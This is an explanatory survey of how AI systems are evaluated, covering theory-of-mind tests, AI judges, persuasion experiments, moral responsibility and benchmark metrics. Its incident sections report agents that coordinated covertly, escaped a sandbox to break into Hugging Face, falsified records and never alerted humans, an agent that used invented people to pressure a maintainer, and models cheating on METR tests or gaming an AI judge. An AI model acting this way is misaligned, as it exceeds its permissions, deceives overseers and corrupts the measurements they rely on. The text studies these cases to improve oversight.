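James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends someone because the speaker doesn't know a relevant fact. Follow-up tests suggested that this low score reflected caution more than a lack of understanding, since GPT-4 could usually work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to that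 answer when the story didn't state it outright.

Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist, had meanwhile made small changes to the standard stories. The following examples are based on his.

| Change to the story | What the girl thinks is in the bag |
|---|---|
| None | Chocolate |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn |
| She cannot read the label | She has no reason to think it is chocolate |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn |

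A model that has only learned how such stories usually end will always answer "chocolate". GPT-3.5 often made this mistake. *FANToM* (2023), a benchmark of theory of mind in conversations, cites Ullman for the conclusion that models don't reason about minds robustly, but notes that worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improve their results.

These experiments used models that are now more than three years old, and current models would probably pass most of Ullman's versions. Passing would not be conclusive, because his stories have been online since 2023 and models may have trained on them. Success on new, unpublished versions would be better evidence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a role-play test in which models state their characters' thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false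 beliefs.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

People who can predict what someone will do normally use that prediction to decide how to act. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab et al., 2024) argues that we cannot assume language models do the same. The paper distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it, and most benchmarks measure only the first.

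Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a defeat −1. They measure how well a player adapts by its average shortfall:

shortfall per round = (1 / T) × Σ (best possible reward − reward obtained)

where T is the number of rounds. A player that has understood the opponent wins every round, for a shortfall of 0. One that chooses at random averages 0 points, for a shortfall of 1.

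| Player | Correct predictions | Shortfall if it followed its predictions | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played about as well as someone choosing at random. Choosing evenly among the three moves is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one that always plays rock. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a test of self-monitoring, many models similarly had some information about their own mistakes but gained nothing from it.

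These models are also old, and a current model that reasons before each move would presumably remember its own prediction and play paper. But *Agentic Large Language Models* still treats the gap between knowing and doing as a serious criticism of theory-of-mind tests, and *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark for functional theory of mind in agents with a body.

In the first row of the table, a program that only records the opponent's last move and what worked adapts almost perfectly, although nobody would say it understands minds. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves, not by how a system solves it. Their test therefore measures adaptation well but insight into beliefs poorly. A harder version would need an opponent whose next move depends on its prediction of the model's move.

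### Simulated conversations and AI judges

SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests social skills in conversation. Two characters with different backgrounds and private goals talk to each other, for example to agree on the price of a used bicycle. Models or people can play either part. A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions and averages the scores. In the invented example below, one seller is honest and the other hides the fact that the frame is cracked.

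| Dimension | Range | Honest seller | Dishonest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability as a character | 0 to 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Reaching the goal | 0 to 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The two sellers have the same average score because a higher price offsets the deception. The separate scores are therefore more informative, and they also distinguish influence from regard for the other person.

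In the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 reached its goals significantly less often than people did. *Lifelong-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) extends the test to a series of conversations between the same characters, which is closer to what Forbus had in mind. All the models it tested became less believable and less successful as the series went on. Better memory helped, but people still did clearly better when success required understanding what had happened earlier.

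SOTOPIA's usual judge is a language model, because human judges are slow and expensive. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. GPT-4 then overestimated how good the trained model was, compared with human judges. The model had apparently learned, in part, to respond in ways that GPT-4 rates highly.

AI judges are more reliable when they check something definite, such as whether a character revealed a secret or what price two negotiators agreed on. They are less reliable on whether a joke was tactless, because that depends on the listener and the culture, and a transcript doesn't record how the listener felt. Human observers have the same difficulty and often disagree. Testers can reduce the problem by asking the participant or observing what that person does afterwards. For instance, a customer's return the next month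 is better evidence of good service than a judge's high mark for empathy.

### The OECD's scale

The OECD rates social interaction on seven dimensions. Three describe the social setting: whether the system has a body, how much it remembers from earlier encounters, and whether it has a distinct identity. The other four are communication, handling emotions, perceiving social cues, and solving social problems. The OECD combines all seven into a scale of five levels.

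| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detects that someone is present and gives scripted responses |
| 2 | Recognises individuals, recalls events, detects emotion from tone and context |
| 3 | Reads body language, infers intentions, takes turns at an intersection |
| 4 | Attracts a waiter's attention, judges when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Fits into any social setting and learns new norms |

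The OECD puts ChatGPT 4o, a model from 2024, at level 2. It credits the model with a strong social memory, but notes that it has limited social perception and no body or sense of identity. Sony's robot dog AIBO is also at level 2, although it is worse at solving social problems and better in the areas where ChatGPT is weak.

We learn little about a chatbot or a robot dog from the fact that they share a level. Text-based systems also have difficulty rising on the scale because level 3 includes reading body language, so newer models could become much better at conversation without moving up. Including body language is reasonable if the aim is to compare machines with the full range of human social life, which takes place mostly in person. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) likewise argues that tests of general intelligence need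 a physical and social environment. But measuring how well AI handles email requires a different scale.

The OECD also states that AI lacks theory of mind and so cannot infer social intentions. Given Strachan's results, "has an unreliable theory of mind" would have been more accurate, even for the models of 2024.

### Persuasion

The OECD's seven dimensions don't include influence, the social ability on which AI has now been best compared with human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the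 change in their ratings with the change after a neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
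| AI models | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

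The AI owed its lead largely to speed. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides. But volume cannot be the whole explanation. The reported increase from coaching implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation afterwards, yet they tied with the AI at human speed, which made about 12. Each of their claims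 seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones.

Persuasion is a hard case for anyone who treats social intelligence as a single ability, because a system that gives people many facts can change their minds without understanding what they believe. The AI in the experiments may still have had this understanding, since it could respond to whatever people wrote. One could test how much such understanding mattered by giving some participants arguments that the AI had written for someone else. If these worked just as well, the AI's persuasiveness would depend little on understanding the individual.

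Regard for others is a separate matter. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. A persuader who doesn't care about the truth is therefore at little disadvantage in a single conversation.

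In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures, but the ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers, but those ratings may only reflect that the AI had persuaded them.

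Most of the influence wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text. Fundraisers might do better on a doorstep, and a friend or doctor might be more persuasive than a fundraiser or an AI.

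A persuasion score should come with separate measures of accuracy and of how the AI treats the person it is trying to persuade. For example, testers could give it cases in which the strongest facts favour the other side, and count how often it says so. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on audiences, who rarely detect false claims.

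## Responsibility for what AI systems do

When an AI system misleads a buyer or deletes the wrong files, the question of who is responsible can mean several things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have clear and direct consequences. These accounts are harder to apply to an AI agent because its developer, the company that deploys it and the person who gives it a task each determine part of what it does.

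### Cause, duty, blame and liability

Suppose a wholesaler lets an AI agent order stock but forbids it to cancel contracts. The agent cancels a dairy's contract to save money, and the dairy has to pour away a day's milk. A week earlier, an engineer had noticed that the agent's account could cancel contracts but did nothing.

| Sense of responsibility | Question | Answer in the example | Can it apply to an AI system? |
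|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led to the loss? | The agent's message, its account settings, the engineer's inaction | Yes |
| Duty | Who had to prevent it? | The wholesaler, and the engineer as part of her job | No, although people can give it rules |
| Blame | Who deserves reproach? | The engineer, and perhaps her managers | Disputed, but probably not today |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay? | Probably the wholesaler | Only if the law gives it legal status |

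Something can cause a loss without having a mind, since a storm could also have made the dairy lose its milk. A duty exists before anything goes wrong, and whoever has it must be able to answer for neglecting it. The wholesaler can write rules for its agent, but it still owes the dairy some care in how it uses the agent.

Blame requires a responsible person, which *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes as someone who can explain her intentions and beliefs, or who is a proper target of reactions such as resentment and praise. A language model can write an explanation and an apology, but its accounts of its own behaviour are unreliable, and we have little reason to think that reproach means anything to it. Blame might be appropriate for a future system that understood and cared about reasons.

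Firms can own property and sign contracts, and courts can make them pay damages. A legislature could give AI systems a similar legal status. But a system without money could not compensate anyone it harmed, and its owner might avoid liability.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that learning machines will do harm for which nobody can justly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

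1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to experience. Nobody can fully check what it has learned, and it has to make mistakes in order to improve.
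4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has more information than they do or works where no expert is available.
5. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
6. Society will not give up these machines, so such cases will become more common.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. If the owner uses it properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third premise, he imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program this behaviour and could not have predicted it.

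Matthias writes in a footnote that even if we know that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He is responding to the argument that whoever deploys a learning machine accepts the risk, because a building's owner knows that the lift will sometimes make mistakes, even though the owner cannot know which passenger it will strand.

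The footnote is the weakest point of Matthias's argument, because we regularly hold people responsible for risks whose exact outcome they could not foresee. We blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though he does not know which child might step into the road. An owner who knows that three lifts in a hundred go wrong can refuse to install them, warn the tenants or keep the stairs open. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers may be responsible for selling the lifts.

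The reply does not fully close the gap. A machine may do harm even though its operator took every reasonable precaution, or it may do harm of a kind that nobody had imagined. In such cases perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the victim may still get compensation, because liability doesn't always depend on blame. In many legal systems, the owner of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does even if he was careful. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, though he mentions taxes and insurance as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

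Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people and programs contributed to a harm. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi discusses networks of people and software whose individually harmless contributions add up to a harmful result. He proposes holding every contributor fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, with some exceptions. This would give each of them a reason to check on the others. The proposal seems harsh on people who could not have prevented the harm, unless the exceptions cover them.

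### Wrong actions without blame

Also in 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed separating morality from responsibility. They hold that an artificial agent can do good or evil even without free will or mental states. People choose some observable features of its behaviour and set a threshold for them. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it.

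The threshold for the wholesaler's agent might be that it ends no contracts, spends at most £5,000 a day and records every order truthfully. Under that threshold, cancelling the dairy's contract was a wrong action, whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. The wholesaler can restrict the agent, retrain it or switch it off even if it doesn't deserve this, much as an owner can muzzle a dog that bites.

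One worry is that people will blame the agent to protect themselves. Floridi and Sanders's view gives them no excuse, since the engineer neglected her duty whatever we call the agent's action. A more practical problem is that, on their view, a single violation makes an agent evil. Almost any heavily used agent would then count as evil, so testers learn more from how often an agent crosses the threshold and how serious the violations are.

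### Four things to record

Testers cannot measure blame, but they can record conduct that helps others to assign responsibility.

| Measure | What testers record | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Actions outside the agent's permissions, per run or per action | Permissions that nobody wrote down |
| Side effects | Damage to others, and failed attempts to cause it | Damage that outsiders happened to prevent |
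| Honesty | Differences between the agent's account and independent logs | Logs that the agent can alter |
| Traceability | Share of actions that records link to a person who authorised them | Approvals that nobody read |

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which covers the steps it took to hide its actions. Twenty-five of the cases involve both.

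The word "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes but makes the score harder to assign. If the wholesaler's agent had misread its instructions, it would have done the dairy the same damage without overreaching. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many were stuck because none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They then reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data.

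OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that program worked. The program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

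The agents' instructions allowed only one specified way to solve each task. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part. Another agent, probably involved in the attack itself, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

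The agents' honesty was also poor. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious attempts to test a technique, and the agents wrote mostly about deceiving the scoring program and seldom about deceiving people. But in about 1,300 transcripts, at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

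An approval has to be traceable to a person, as one exchange between AI agents shows. An agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The approval could be traced only to the second agent, which had no authority to give it.

Matthias's argument fits part of this case, because nobody at OpenAI chose the target and the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. But the company had more control than Matthias assumes. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, although the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that this software would have alerted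 its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

Someone who can reduce a risk a hundredfold has much control over it, even without knowing exactly what will go wrong. OpenAI therefore had the duty to prevent the attack, and it accepts that the incident should never have occurred. Blaming a particular person is harder, because the people who saw the early signs did not lead the response in July.

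The evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company under an agreement that excluded its safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every important removal. They had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved and searching their training data.

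### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

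| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most that the models could do. The agents therefore did not have to break out of the test environment. AISI had not told them to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The error can't explain all of the behaviour, because some agents that had the necessary instructions behaved the same way.

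The 21% for Mythos 5 is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The 0% for the other five models isn't very reassuring, because each had only about nine runs. Even if the runs were independent, nine runs without any such action would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

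AISI does not know when the agent understood that its targets were real, or whether it thought they were part of the exercise. Mistaking real targets for part of an exercise could excuse a person, but it does not affect AISI's own duty. The institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

These agents would have scored perfectly on a measure based only on damage, although the maintainer deserves the credit for the lack of damage. AISI now plans to monitor agents during tests and to limit in advance what they can access.

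### One model with three time horizons

Even an ordinary test of ability can depend on a judgement about conduct. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

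| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference is equivalent to a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

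A simplified example shows where the differences come from. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It cheats on eight and solves six of the other 12. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers drop the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the slope used earlier for METR's curve, these rates imply horizons of about 6, 16 and 43 hours.

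How to count cheating depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who needs work done within the rules should count it as failure. Someone who wants to know what a model could achieve by any means, perhaps to judge how dangerous it is, has some reason to count it as success. But copying an answer from a badly protected test does not show that the model could do 270 hours of real work. Leaving the cheating attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. Leaving them out also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

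The usual rule can also underestimate ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result depends partly on the people who wrote the test.

### Why incident counts rise

On 4 August 2026, two testing organisations reported further cases of models attacking outside systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described them as part of a growing string of disclosures. It is tempting to read such a series as evidence that AI systems are behaving worse. But the number of published incidents depends on more than behaviour:

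published incidents = runs × breaches per run × share detected and published

In this invented example, agents become much better behaved while the published count rises eightfold.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Breaches per million runs | 20 | 8 |
| Breaches | 20 | 80 |
| Share detected and published | 25% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 5 | 40 |

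One disclosure can also lead to others. After its own incident, AISI began checking past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Any cases it finds will add to the count, even though the behaviour is old. METR updates its catalogue whenever it finds new cases, so its total is unlikely to fall.

The number of incidents also depends on the unit used to count them. The results of AISI's tests could be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one main line of activity, and the attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or as 700 agents breaking their instructions. A list with one entry per incident gives that attack the same weight as a single agent deleting a file. A useful record would therefore include the severity of each case and the number of runs in which it could have happened.

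METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far less misconduct, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

Rates are easier to interpret if the detection method stays the same. After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the environment had become more frequent as training went on, and that training had then rewarded this behaviour. More use or disclosure cannot explain that rise, but only OpenAI has the records needed to check it.

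## The argument that no single metric is enough

Measures of the same system can point in different directions. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks that take people many hours, but it did badly on ARC-AGI-3 and often cheated in METR's tests. Many researchers doubt that one number could sum this up. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The development of AI has several dimensions, such as reasoning, autonomy and social intelligence.
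2. These come apart in practice, so a system's score on one may be a poor guide to its score on another.
3. Merging them into one number requires weights, and no measurement supplies these.
4. Once a single published number becomes a target, developers optimise for it, and it becomes a worse measure.
5. As people give AI systems new roles, a fixed metric stops tracking what matters.
6. No single metric is therefore enough.

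Premises 1 to 3 belong together. Premises 4 and 5 would count against using a single metric even if AI developed along only one dimension.

### Abilities that come apart

Two properties are separate dimensions if a system can improve in one without improving in the other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google DeepMind framework, also uses ten divisions, but not the same ones. For example, it includes attention and metacognition, while *A Definition of AGI* has domains for mathematics and speed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities as *A Definition of AGI* but keeps only five domains.

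The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on who draws up the list, but the first premise requires only that there be more than one. The strongest case for a separate dimension is authority, because permission to act isn't an ability and no test of ability could include it.

GPT-5 illustrates the second premise. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. One example task in that domain is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

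Defenders of a single index can reply that benchmark scores tend to rise together, which makes the Epoch Capabilities Index possible. But even if scores on two dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, predicting one from the other still produces errors that are typically 44% as large as those made without knowing either score. The known correlations also come from the abilities that people test most. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so we know much less about whether these abilities rise with the rest.

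Epoch AI considers its index very useful for detecting whether progress has sped up, and a rough overall measure is enough for that. Deciding whether to let a particular agent work unsupervised requires more than an overall measure, because one weakness may matter more than everything the agent does well.

### Combining the scores

Suppose testers score two systems from 0 to 100 on mathematics, programming, writing and self-monitoring. System A gets 90, 90, 90 and 10, while system B gets 65 on each. The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root.

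| Rule | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 90 | 65 | A |
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 | A |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 65 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 65 | B |

The arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness, and the best choice can depend on the work. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of success. If each job needs only one of the four abilities, and the four kinds of job are equally common, system A completes 70% of them and system B 65%, which are their arithmetic means. If every job needs all four abilities in turn, A completes 7% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B 18%. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as these products. The minimum suits an owner who can't tolerate a serious weakness in any ability.

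The ranking depends on the weights as well as the rule for combining scores. With the arithmetic mean, A stays ahead only while self-monitoring counts for less than about 31% of the total. Giving each ability 25% is also a choice, though it may look neutral. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage. With ten equally weighted domains, speed alone adds nine points out of 100 to its total, although many people would hesitate to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new.

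The choice of units can change how much each score counts in an arithmetic mean. If one of the four scores were a time horizon, expressing it in minutes instead of hours would multiply it by 60, and it could dominate the other three. The geometric mean avoids this problem, because multiplying all scores on one dimension by 60 leaves the ranking unchanged. But it requires scales with a true zero. If the testers had set the zero 100 points lower, A's scores would be 190, 190, 190 and 110, and its geometric mean would be 165.7, just above B's 165. The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero, so a geometric mean that included it would have little meaning.

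Weights derived from the data depend on which benchmarks are in the collection. One method gives more weight to the benchmarks that best predict the others. If someone adds ten more programming tests, programming ability will predict the rest of the collection better and so get more weight, even though it matters no more than before.

The purpose of a combined score can determine how much weight each ability gets, which measurement can't do. In May 2026 the OECD published an index of how far current AI falls short of each occupation's requirements in nine areas. As a simplified example, suppose AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction. A job that requires exactly these levels has a gap of zero, and one that requires level 3 in language and level 4 in social interaction has a gap of two. The OECD finds that, by this measure, AI comes closest to meeting the requirements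 of administrative work and routine information processing.

The third premise is therefore true of any measure of AI development in general. People can reasonably combine scores to answer a specific question, but the combined score applies only to that question.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

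A benchmark score can be inflated without any cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, tests each on a benchmark with a typical error of 3 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, the published score will be 5.6 points too high, because the developer has in effect selected the luckiest version.

Developers can also focus their effort on whatever a metric measures. Epoch AI suggests that companies with limited resources may concentrate on a few central fields, such as coding, and neglect many other economically valuable ones. If so, their models are further behind the leaders than the headline scores indicate. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that companies can also "juice" their numbers more directly, by training on material very similar or identical to the test.

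AI systems can also pursue a score themselves, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Goodhart's law does more damage the further a score is from what people want. The gap is almost zero in chess, but it is wide for a benchmark of programming tasks with automatic checks, because a model can pass the checks with code that nobody could maintain.

A profile offers only partial protection against gaming. To look good on ten published scores, a developer has to raise all ten, and the easiest way may be to build a better model. But each score remains a target, and the developer still has no reason to improve anything outside the profile. Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and an independent audit, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions to see whether the score drops. These remedies work for a single metric too, so the fourth premise is a better argument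 for secret and varied tests than for a profile.

### New roles

Early language models mostly answered questions, so it made sense to test them that way. Companies now let agents change software, spend money and write to customers, but exam scores are weak evidence of whether an agent will stay within its permissions. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit their list. Some systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distances with laser light.

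The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* takes the opposite view. It argues that a framework built on human abilities should stay useful until AI surpasses the full range of human performance, because those abilities change little over time. This seems right about which abilities to list, but not about how much each one matters. Reading a person's mood was irrelevant to Deep Blue, but it matters a great deal for a system that looks after elderly people.

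Replacing a metric also breaks the trend that people wanted to follow. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. They change the basket of goods as habits change, then link the new series to the old one through a period that both cover. Epoch AI links old and new benchmarks in its index in much the same way. The fifth premise thus rules out a metric that nobody updates, but not a single index whose makers renew it regularly. Renewal also doesn't settle how much weight a new role should get, which is the issue raised in the third premise.

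### Thresholds and free choice

Laws and safety policies have to specify when a rule applies. A single number makes this easy, because stricter duties can begin above a certain value, but a rule can also set a separate threshold for each of several measures. In many countries, for example, people who want a driving licence must pass a theory test, a practical test and an eyesight check, and doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another.

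Rules about danger need the opposite logic. They should apply as soon as one score is too high, because a system that is expert at attacking computer networks may be dangerous even if it is bad at everything else. An average could hide that danger. If system A's 90 for programming included skill at hacking, its weak self-monitoring would lower the average without making anyone safer. Weak Layer's *Humanitas ex machina*, a blog post critical of human benchmarks, likewise points out that today's models can do serious harm even though they are still worse than people in many ways.

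Using several thresholds leads to more errors. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a safe system over its limit, and the errors are independent, about 40% of safe systems will exceed at least one limit. Regulators can repeat borderline tests, but this takes time and money. The need for thresholds is therefore a good reason to keep the number of dimensions small, but not to reduce it to one.

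The more serious worry is that a profile lets everyone choose the dimension that suits them. If testers compare two equally good systems on ten dimensions, with some random error, each system has a 99.9% chance of coming first on at least one, so both developers can almost always advertise theirs as the better system at something.

*Gubernaut* (2026), which presents software for regulating the simulated emotions of AI agents, illustrates how this could happen. It relates the software to DeepMind's ten faculties and claims to have measured two of them. For a third, social cognition, it reports improved behaviour but no score against a human baseline. An advertisement could mention only these three, but the paper covers all ten and classes each of the other seven as a design feature, as inherited from the underlying model, or as outside its scope.

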